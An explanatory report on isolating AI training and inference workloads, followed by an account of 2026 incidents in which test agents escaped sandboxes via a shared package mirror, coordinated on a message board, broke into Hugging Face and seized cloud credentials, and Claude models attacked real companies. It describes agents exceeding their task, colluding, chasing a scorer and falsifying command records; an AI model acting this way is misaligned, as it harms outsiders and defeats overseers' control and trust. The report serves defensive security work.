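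The simplest way to share a GPU is *time-slicing*, in which programs take turns on it. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that this provides no memory or fault isolation between programs. A program that uses more memory than expected can leave too little for the others. NVIDIA's MPS mode lets programs use the GPU simultaneously. Newer versions give each program its own memory addresses, but NVIDIA notes that a fatal error in one program can still force a reset that stops the rest.

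*Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) divides a GPU in hardware. Each partition has its own memory, cache and processing units, according to Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* and NVIDIA. This separation need not slow workloads down. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* reports about 1.00 request a second per GPU with MIG and 0.76 with time-slicing, for a set of small speech models. The partitions have fixed sizes, and only some GPUs support them. Two containers on separate partitions of one machine still share the host's kernel and driver, so MIG does not protect against container escapes.

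A host can instead pass a whole GPU to one virtual machine, as Amazon does with hardware devices in its standard rented machines. The driver then runs inside that virtual machine, so code that compromises the driver gains control of the virtual machine rather than the host. Performance stays close to bare hardware, but nobody else can use the GPU in the meantime, even if the customer's model needs only a tenth of it. The host also has to restrict which memory the GPU can access, because a GPU can read and write memory without going through the processor.

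Data can remain in a GPU's memory after a job ends. That memory isn't necessarily cleared before another program uses it, so a card that moves from one customer to another could still hold fragments of the first customer's prompts or model. The provider therefore needs to reset the card or clear its memory between customers. With time-slicing, there is no natural point to do this because the customers are on the card together. The risk to Fernhill is small while it rents whole machines from a provider that clears them, and larger if it buys cheap hours on a shared card.

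*Confidential computing* addresses a different threat, a host that reads its guests' data. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the host can't read it. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs extend this protection to the card by blocking the host from the card's memory and encrypting traffic between the card and the virtual machine. Before sending any data, the customer can check a signed statement of what hardware and software is running. This could keep patients' messages from a dishonest employee of the cloud provider, but it doesn't protect against a malicious model that Fernhill itself has loaded, because the model is already inside the protected area. gVisor's *Security Model* also notes that adding memory encryption or virtualization doesn't guarantee a smaller attack surface.

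### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Containers usually get access to NVIDIA GPUs through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, part of which runs on the host with high privileges while the container starts. A flaw in the toolkit can undo the isolation of every container on the machine, however carefully the owner configured them.

The toolkit has had such a flaw in each of the last three years. One of them, CVE-2024-0132, affected versions 1.16.1 and earlier in the default configuration. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, a specially made container image could gain access to the host's files. NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.16.2.

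Wiz discovered the second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which also scored 9.0. It let a malicious container take full control of its host, according to Digital Watch's *Nvidia’s container toolkit patched after critical bug*. The flaw affects every toolkit version up to 1.17.7 and every version up to 25.3.0 of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed it. In *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, gave its sites a week to apply the patch or a workaround, or remove the software.

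Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* treats the flaw as less serious because an attacker must already be running code in a container and can't attack over the internet. That is fair for a company whose containers hold only its own software. But these limits don't protect a hosting service, where every customer can already run code in a container, and they wouldn't protect Fernhill if an engineer loaded a poisoned model.

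Like the 2024 flaw, CVE-2026-24260, found in 2026, lets an attacker change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722* (2026) gives it a score of 8.5. The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.19.0, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version.

Patches fix each flaw, but similar flaws have appeared repeatedly, so it makes sense to plan for another. gVisor's developers say their tool doesn't help against attacks on the software that sets up a container before the sandbox starts, so it may not protect against these flaws. It is safer to put the toolkit inside a virtual machine that has the GPU to itself. Code that escapes a container through the toolkit then reaches only that virtual machine, and needs a second flaw to reach the host.

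### Matching the isolation to the work

DeepSeek's platform uses containers for most software-engineering tasks, microVMs for security tasks, and full virtual machines when an agent needs an operating system such as Android. For GPUs, Microsoft recommends MIG for production and time-slicing for experiments. The table extends this approach to the other kinds of AI workload. In each case, the choice depends mainly on whose code runs and who else would be harmed if it escaped.

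| Workload | Suitable isolation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on prepared files with the company's own code | Containers on machines that no other group uses | Little outside code runs, and the job needs the GPUs at full speed |
| Opening a downloaded model or dataset that contains code | gVisor or a microVM, with no GPU and no production credentials | A stranger's code runs, but only briefly, so the overhead hardly matters |
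| Ordinary coding tasks in training and evaluation | Containers inside virtual machines, or gVisor where the software works under it | Thousands run at once, and a crash should not take down the physical machine |
| Tests of a model's hacking ability | MicroVMs on dedicated machines | The model is trying to break software, and virtual machines have flaws too |
| Agents working for many customers | A new microVM for each session | Customers share neither a kernel nor leftover files |
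| Several small models in production at one company | MIG partitions | One model's fault or memory use does not stop the others |
| Experiments by colleagues on one GPU | Time-slicing | It is cheap, and the colleagues can tolerate a crash and see one another's data |
| Different customers' code on GPUs | A whole GPU passed to each virtual machine and cleared afterwards | The driver and the Container Toolkit stay inside the customer's own virtual machine |
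| Sensitive data on a host that the customer does not trust | A confidential virtual machine with a GPU that supports it | The host cannot read the data while the model uses it |

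## How are networks, identities and data separated at each stage?

A Fernhill training job in a well-built microVM could still send patients' messages to a stranger's storage if its network and role allowed the upload. The job's reach depends on the accounts, network rules, roles and copies of data around the sandbox.

### Accounts and networks

AWS's *Integrating a traditional cloud workload with Amazon Bedrock* puts a company's generative AI in one account and the application that uses it in another. The two communicate only through the interface of Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. This limits the damage from a mishap and lets each account have its own security rules. Fernhill instead separates research from everything live, including live models. That seems better for a small company, because a live model runs on reviewed code and fixed parameters, while a training cluster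 runs something new most days.

Inside each account, the safest starting point is a virtual network with no route to the internet. Engineers then write an *allowlist* of permitted destinations, and the network blocks everything else. Some services, such as Amazon's managed machine learning service SageMaker, let training and inference containers reach the internet by default. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) warns that a malicious library in such a container could send the customer's data to a remote host. Customers can turn on a setting called network isolation, or restrict the traffic with their own virtual network, which they might configure wrongly.

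With SageMaker's network isolation on, the container has no AWS credentials and can't connect to any outside service, even Amazon's own storage. If a job uses several machines, they can communicate only with one another. SageMaker's own processes on the machine download the training data and collect the logs, according to AWS's support pages. Because this trusted software moves the data, the unfamiliar code needs no outside connection or credentials that it could misuse. Unfortunately, AWS's ready-made reinforcement learning containers don't support the setting because they need direct access to storage, and reinforcement learning jobs often run model-written code.

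An allowlist of network addresses is too coarse for cloud storage, because a job that can reach Fernhill's buckets can usually reach other customers' buckets through the same service. AWS addresses this with a *data perimeter*, a set of organisation-wide rules. The rules in AWS's *Perimeter implementation* allow only trusted identities to access trusted resources from expected networks. If a training job tries to upload tickets to an untrusted bucket, AWS refuses the request even if the job's role permits uploads.

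The perimeter has gaps. Some of its rules apply only to requests that use the private connection between a network and a cloud service, so they don't cover requests that reach another Amazon region by a different route. A database inside the customer's own network may not check cloud identities, so it still needs a firewall and its own logins.

### Roles and secrets

Each job should have its own role. NIST's January 2026 draft suggests separate identities for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring programs, and would limit each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* describes a role for fine-tuning jobs that can read the training and validation data and write to an output bucket. After an incident, separate roles let investigators see which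 job made a request and disable its role without stopping other jobs.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. They help less against malicious code that is still running on the worker, because it can get a new credential from the metadata service whenever the old one expires. Fernhill should block its job containers from the metadata service, as Wiz recommended after testing Hugging Face. A trusted program outside the container can fetch whatever the job needs.

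Engineers should also keep passwords out of *environment variables*, the settings that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face describes a specially made dataset that caused a worker to disclose its environment variables, including production credentials, without running any commands for the attacker. A secrets manager, which gives each password only to approved identities, would have left fewer credentials there. But code that takes over an approved program can still request the password, so it is better for the job to have no access to it.

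### Indirect routes out

A job without internet access still needs software packages, so many research environments include a *package mirror*, an internal server that supplies copies of public packages. If the mirror downloads missing packages from the internet when a job requests them, it becomes a *transitive path*, an indirect route out of an environment through a service that the environment is allowed to use. A flaw that lets the job choose what the mirror fetches gives the job internet access too, which is how OpenAI's test agents reached the internet in July 2026. A web cache that fetches pages for jobs carries the same risk.

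Logging services and private links are easier to overlook. A job can write customer data into its logs, and the company may forward those logs to another account. AWS lists log forwarding, event rules and shared snapshots of disks or databases among the settings that can send data to outside accounts. A perimeter rule that checks who owns a resource misses these cases, because the company owns the log or snapshot and only its settings point to an outside account.

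A private link connects a network to a service without crossing the public internet, but the service may still accept requests to store data anywhere. According to AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies*, the default policy on such a link grants full access, and some services don't support a stricter one.

OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access is insufficient when jobs can exploit shared services, cloud infrastructure or private links. Shared services are therefore part of the isolation boundary, and the owner of each one should work out what a job could reach after taking complete control of it. If a package mirror downloads on request, a job that controls it could reach the whole internet. Fernhill can reduce this access by having a separate intake job download and check packages, so that the mirror needs no internet connection.

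OpenAI's new design bars high-risk jobs from direct and indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for specific tasks. It restricts traffic both at the sandbox and in the wider cluster, and aims to stop jobs and compromised services from changing their own network rules. A second layer adds protection only if one mistake can't remove both, so it adds none if the same administrator password controls the sandbox rules and the cluster firewall.

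A shared service that accepts uploads links jobs to each other. OpenAI meant to isolate most of its agents from one another but gave them access to the same package service. The agents left each other messages there using a shared credential, without exploiting any flaw. A malicious job could use similar access to replace a package that other jobs install. Jobs should therefore have read-only access to a package mirror. If they need to write data, for instance to a cache of intermediate results, each job needs its own storage area and credential.

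### Copies of data for training

A training job reads its whole dataset, often several times, so it can't work through an interface that releases one record at a time. Researchers need a copy of the data, and the main decision is what to leave out. Fernhill can drop every field the model won't use, then *mask* the rest by replacing real names and phone numbers with realistic false ones. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written jointly with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends masking where possible because it keeps the overall distribution of values while exposing less of the real data.

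Free text is harder to mask than a column of phone numbers. A receptionist might write that "the dentist's daughter" has two bookings on Tuesday, which identifies a patient in a small town without naming anyone. AWS suggests scanning training files with Macie, its tool for finding sensitive data, but a scanner is likely to miss descriptions like this. NSA also lists *differential privacy*, which adds noise to mathematically guarantee how much privacy a dataset or query preserves. The agency warns that the noise can make the model less accurate and such techniques may need too much computation to be practical.

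Data should be copied in one direction, from production to research. A job in the production account writes a dated snapshot to a transfer bucket, which the research account is allowed to read. If research fetched the data itself, it would need a credential for the production database, and any malicious code on the cluster could try to use that credential. NSA recommends signing a dataset when it arrives, so that later tampering is detectable. Signing doesn't detect harmful content that was already in the dataset, and anyone who can send Fernhill a support ticket can put text into its training data.

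Fernhill's training snapshot consists of real correspondence, so it should have nearly the same protection as the database it came from, unless the masking is very good. NIST's draft suggests that stolen data may matter less during development and training than after deployment. That may be true of sensor readings from factory machines, one of the draft's two use cases, but it is doubtful for Fernhill's snapshot.

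### Moving a model into production

*Promotion* is the step that turns a research checkpoint into a model that production servers will load. It needs care because it moves the model from a less trusted environment to a more trusted one. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advises organisations to inspect models in a secure development zone before running them in their main environment. Each new version should be fully evaluated for accuracy, performance and security before it replaces the old one.

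At Fernhill, the training job saves a candidate model in the research account. A release job copies it, rejects any file that can run code and tests the model in a sandbox. An engineer who didn't train the model approves the result. The release job then computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a key that no research job can use. Production servers load only models with a valid signature. The NSA guidance also recommends keeping a hash and an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof place, so the company can quickly restore the last good version.

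The signed package should include the model's configuration and standing instructions as well as its parameters, since NIST notes that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour. A valid signature means that the servers are running the model that passed the tests, but a model that someone has trained to misbehave only when its input contains a rare phrase may still pass every test.

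### Serving a model that uses live data

A support assistant is more useful if it can look up the customer's history. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the application searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt. The simplest design lets the server read every customer's documents and instructs the model to show each user only their own. Access control then depends on the model following that instruction, which a cleverly worded request may cause it to ignore.

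AWS recommends passing the user's identity with each search, so that the document store returns only what that user may see. The model then can't reveal another customer's documents, because they never enter the prompt. The identity has to come from the login rather than from anything the user or the model writes. The filter also depends on correct labels, so a ticket filed under the wrong clinic will appear in that clinic's answers. Conversation histories and stored answers need the same separation between customers.

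Filtering can't remove what a model has learned from its training data. If Fernhill fine-tunes one model on every clinic's tickets, the model that answers one clinic's questions may have memorised fragments of other clinics' correspondence. NSA's general rule is to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. By that rule, only people who may read all the tickets should be able to use a model trained on them unmasked. NIST's draft also quotes a finding that attackers can extract more training data when they already know more specific details, and a clinic employee may know a lot about patients who have moved to a competitor. Fernhill could train a separate model for each clinic, but with hundreds of small clinics, masking the tickets thoroughly is the realistic choice.

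### Fernhill's support model

Suppose Fernhill wants a second model to draft replies when clinics report problems with the booking software. A typical ticket says that Mrs Haddad's Tuesday appointment appears twice. Each night, an export job in the production account removes the fields the model doesn't need, masks the names and writes the tickets to the transfer bucket. Two engineers fine-tune a downloaded base model on these tickets in the research account, where jobs have no internet access. The release job runs in a small third account so that neither researchers nor live services can use the signing key.

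Once the model is live, a receptionist logs in and describes a problem. The application passes the clinic's identity to a retrieval service, which finds that clinic's earlier tickets, and the inference server drafts a reply. Fernhill's support staff correct the draft before sending it, and the corrections become training data for the next version.

| Crossing | Who may make it | What an attacker at that point could reach |
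|---|---|---|
| Models and packages enter from the internet | An intake job, when an engineer asks | The internet and the files that research will install, but no tickets |
| Tickets leave production | The nightly export job | Every ticket before masking, and the contents of the next training set |
| A training job reads tickets and saves checkpoints | That job's own role | The masked tickets and that job's checkpoints, with no direct way to send them out |
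| Research jobs install packages | Any research job, with read-only access to the mirror | From the mirror, every job that installs from it, but not the internet |
| Research jobs send logs | Any research job, with permission only to add entries | From the logging service, any ticket text that jobs have logged |
| A model moves to production | The release job, after a second engineer approves | The signing key, and so the choice of model that clinics use, but no stored tickets |
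| Servers load the signed model | The inference servers, with read-only access | The questions and replies of every clinic using the service at the time |
| The application looks up earlier tickets | The retrieval service, using the clinic's identity | With one stolen login, that clinic's tickets; from the service itself, every clinic's |
| Corrected replies return to research | The nightly export job | A way to put misleading text into the next model |
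| Someone changes a role or network rule | Two named administrators | Everything in the accounts they administer |

The training cluster runs most of the unfamiliar code, but an attacker who compromised it would gain relatively little. Apart from administrators' access, the export job and the retrieval service create the greatest exposure, because both can read every clinic's tickets. Neither needs to run a model or install new packages often, so Fernhill can keep them small and review every change. Fernhill could reduce the exposure further by having the database check the clinic's identity. A compromised retrieval service could then read only the tickets of clinics whose logins it had received.

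Corrected replies are an easily missed route for data into the model because they look like ordinary feedback. NSA's data guidance says organisations should hold user feedback that enters a model to the same security standards as training data. At Fernhill, this means sending corrected replies through the same masking and release checks as the original tickets, even when the correction is small.

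### What official guidance recommends

The NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* describes it as advice for organisations that run AI systems developed by somebody else. The advice applies best to systems on an organisation's own premises or in a private cloud. Fernhill rents public cloud machines, so it has to adapt the advice.

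For the deployment environment, NSA recommends that the person accountable for the organisation's cybersecurity also be accountable for the AI system's. The organisation should identify its security boundaries and where the AI system fits within them. It should protect the boundary between the AI system and the rest of its IT, run models in hardened containers or virtual machines, monitor the network and configure firewalls with allowlists. NSA also recommends encrypting the model's parameters, storing them in a separate restricted zone and requiring two people for privileged access.

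Most of this is established IT practice, as NSA acknowledges, and it remains a sound minimum. The guidance is weaker on traffic leaving the environment. It recommends being able to disconnect all inbound connections to the models in a major incident, but this wouldn't stop code already inside from sending data out. It addresses the risk that outsiders may steal a model, manipulate it or insert malicious code into it, but doesn't discuss a model that attempts to escape its environment without outside direction.

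The 2025 data guidance later added advice on signing and masking datasets, and NIST's draft added separate identities for each part of an AI system. The draft is written for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures, so applying it to language models takes some judgement. NIST planned to release the first two volumes for public comment by the end of June 2026. In October, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, had a new name but still offered only the January outline.

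*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), the full text of the joint guidance on agents that CISA announced in May, includes a scenario close to Fernhill's. An attacker compromises an outside scheduling component used by an agent that sorts support tickets. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up. Because the agent's environment is poorly separated, the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and denying agents write access to logs. Fernhill's jobs need to add log entries, so a trusted collector should write them, and no job should be able to edit or delete old ones.

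### What the separation costs

Copies of data are the most lasting burden. They are cheap to store, but when a clinic leaves Fernhill and asks for its tickets to be deleted, someone has to find those tickets in the database, the transfer bucket, several dated snapshots and the backups. Checkpoints may also have memorised some of the tickets, and deleting a snapshot doesn't change a model trained on it. Fernhill can limit the work by giving each snapshot an expiry date and recording which models used it.

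Research also becomes slower. An engineer who wants to try a new library has to wait for the intake job to check it, and an urgent fix to the model has to wait for the other engineer, who may be on holiday. These delays tempt people to copy a password into a job's settings or open a connection for the afternoon. A mirror that adds common packages within minutes may therefore improve security more than a stricter one that everybody tries to avoid. Separate caches also make jobs repeat some of each other's work, which matters more at a large laboratory than at Fernhill.

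Exceptions to a data perimeter become harder to manage as they accumulate. An example on AWS's security blog starts with a network policy containing one statement, which allows the company's identities to use the company's resources. Access to Amazon's store of pre-trained models requires a second statement, and access to a partner's bucket requires a third. The third statement must also specify the partner's account, because if the partner deletes the bucket, someone else could create one with the same name. Each exception is reasonable, but after two years, staff may not remember which ones the company still needs.

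OpenAI reports that gaps often come from human error or from several apparently unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Reviewing each change separately won't reliably catch these gaps, so OpenAI recommends continually testing the important restrictions with AI agents that try to break them. Fernhill can start more simply, with a scheduled job on the training cluster that tries to reach an outside website, another job's files and the production database, and alerts both engineers if any attempt succeeds.

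## What did the 2026 failures of AI test environments show?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past several of these separations while the company was testing how well its models could hack. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, disclosed incidents of their own. In each case, the people at risk were mostly outsiders who had no say in how the test environment was built.

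### The environment OpenAI built

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model attacks a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieves a hidden string of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, each attempt ran in its own container, with a command line and other ordinary tools but no direct internet access. Packages came from an internal mirror that ran JFrog's Artifactory software. The mirror had its own internet connection for downloading packages, and many jobs used the same credential to log in to it.

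OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking by its models, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It relied on the containers and the network to keep the agents away from the internet, the host machines and one another.

### How the agents reached the internet

The problems began during training on 8 May, two months before the break-in, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them without internet access, so it tried to make the mirror fetch them and failed. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a note on the mirror asking any other agent to upload the file. By the next day more agents had found such notes and were adding their own. The boundary between agents had failed because they could all write to the mirror.

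The boundary between the research environment and the internet had failed by 26 May, when agents used the mirror to send requests to the internet. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload used OpenAI's web cache to write to Hugging Face, with access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence that these writes were connected to the July intrusion, which came more than six weeks later.

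On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the mirror, so the separation between its users and administrators had failed too. They kept this access for over a week and could run commands on the mirror. Their traffic overloaded it, and it went down late on 4 July. Responders who investigated the next day found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created, and took the mirror offline.

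On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the flaw, limited the requests that agents could make and rebuilt the mirror. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The repairs closed the openings that the responders knew about, but the new mirror still connected the agents to the internet and to each other. Agents reached a public website through the new mirror just after midnight UTC on 8 July. That afternoon they set up a new message board by writing messages in the names of folders. This required little more than permission to install packages.

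On 9 July, two agents also gained full control of the virtual machines that held their containers. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network rules blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the mirror instead. A stronger sandbox alone would not have kept the agents offline, because the first agent had reached the internet a day before any escaped from a container.

### Inside Hugging Face

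The agents guessed that Hugging Face might have material related to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 working credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the message board. The credentials were for ordinary user accounts, which should have had no access to production. But any user can upload a dataset, and Hugging Face's production workers automatically process uploads.

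The first boundary to fail at Hugging Face was the one between a customer's data and the worker that reads it. Early on 11 July, a dataset caused a worker to disclose production credentials, and by that afternoon an agent was running its own commands on a worker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the company's data-processing pipeline the place where AI platforms are uniquely exposed.

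Several further boundaries gave way over the next day and a half:

- **Worker and cloud identity.** The workers could get their node's temporary credentials from the metadata service. Wiz had crossed the same kind of boundary at Hugging Face in 2024, in a different service.
- **Worker and node.** An agent used a worker's permissions in the cluster to gain full control of the machine under it.
- **One cluster and the next.** A worker's account could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. That tool listed about 54 destinations.
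- **The company network and outsiders.** Stolen credentials let the agents add an outside computer to Hugging Face's private network, which got them past the network rules protecting its source code.

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to one of the repositories, but it never became part of the software.

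Some limits held. One agent obtained a node's credentials and could read information about that node, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets because the credentials had a narrow role. A broader role elsewhere in the same company made it possible to reach other clusters. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets, applications or published packages.

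The agents did much of this from other people's computers. An agent took over a customer's container on Modal, another cloud platform, through the customer's application, which required no login, and used the container as a base. Modal's own isolation held, so the agent did not affect other customers. The agents also stored files in an account at a service that OpenAI doesn't name, using a password the account's owner had leaked.

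### Control of OpenAI's own cloud

Agents also attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure. These attacks didn't contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, but they show more directly what an AI workload can do once it reaches the control plane.

On 9 July an agent tampered with the mirror so that the name of a trusted container image pointed to an image the agent had supplied. A job that requested the trusted image could have run the agent's code, but OpenAI found no sign that any did. On 13 July agents copied the key the mirror uses to sign administrators' credentials. On 19 July agents using a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the mirror anyone could read. They made themselves administrators again without needing a new flaw, which shows that deleting an intruder's accounts achieves little if the intruder can still make new ones.

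The agents then escaped the mirror's container through a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel. From the host machine, they took full control of a Kubernetes cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager, including some that belonged to the company's security monitoring tool.

Agents then used the credentials they had collected to create public *load balancers*, cloud resources that receive traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. Although the agents had started in a network designed to block outgoing traffic, these credentials gave them permission to open a new route for incoming traffic. OpenAI says this potentially exposed a limited part of its research infrastructure. It says none of this affected customers' data or its products.

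### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through a combination of security signals that its monitoring system had sorted using language models. The company cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the incident on 16 July, still not knowing whose agents were responsible. To reconstruct the attack, it ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models refused to analyze the log because it was full of attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

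OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual identity requests connected to the mirror. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had therefore detected the agents at least six days before OpenAI, which was running them, connected them to the attack on Hugging Face.

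OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

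### What the two companies changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It required every job in this research environment to use a microVM and at first denied all jobs outgoing connections. It also blocked the creation of public load balancers. It cut the jobs off from the mirror, then removed the mirror from the environment. The new design puts risky jobs behind two independent network layers.

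Removing the mirror was probably the most important of these changes, because a microVM connected to the same mirror would have left the main route open.

The other large change is meant to stop tests faster. OpenAI is building tools to stop evaluations across the company by task or type of agent. Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and their actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also working on ways to stop a test automatically when nobody answers. These measures address the failure on 27 June, when people saw the activity and let it continue.

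OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but recognising a known incident in hindsight is easier than detecting a new one.

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters will run. The agents had moved through its clusters over a weekend, and Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. JFrog has fixed the mirror software. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counts eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the release notes.

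### Was it a rare confluence?

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, calls the incident a "warning shot".

The first description has some merit, because the agents needed several previously unknown flaws and most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined in. But each part of the combination was common at OpenAI. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. OpenAI had trained the main model, an internal research prototype, to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe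 the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent during one of the training runs behind that model. The July break-in may have been unlikely on any given day, but these conditions lasted for weeks, which makes some incident of the kind seem much less surprising.

The best outside evidence comes from two staff of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one of the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI reading transcripts and messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

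The investigators also explain more clearly why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They continued because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, and they hoped Hugging Face's private data would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check.

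Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway to help the group. One agent coordinated others, sending about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts. METR judges that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run. The abilities of one agent are therefore a poor guide to what containment must withstand when a thousand agents are connected.

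The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether agents managed to falsify the record of their actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had falsified the record of a command, so that the transcript showed a different action from the one the computer performed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The falsifications METR found were small tests, so the practical difference may be slight. A company would still be wise to keep a record of network traffic and cloud requests outside the agents' reach rather than rely only on the sandbox's reports.

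METR's work can't establish whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its safeguards, its response and the earlier events in training. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published version. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The evidence about the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate them.

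### Anthropic and an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six used environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

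These agents didn't have to defeat any boundary to get online. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, obtaining credentials and several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so it was available. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

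Anthropic began its review and suspended its hacking tests on 23 July, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

While preparing transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found that its first search had missed some runs with internet access, including an incident from January with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This raised the total to seven runs and four incidents. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

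Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had good reason to believe it was in a simulation. In a later study, it concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most of the replays.

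The environments' setup and the model's behaviour can both explain what happened. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, but a more careful model would also have stopped on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

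It has since added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation, and outside testers must confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. They should also let the model try to escape under supervision, check that each task has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment, because an instruction such as "you should not access the internet" remains correct even if somebody has left a connection open.

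Anthropic also ran a different set of monitors, which read transcripts after the fact, on the old incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to the same conclusion.

### AISI and a connection left open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the network worked as designed. AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools and so the test would show what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' filters on hacking. The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems.

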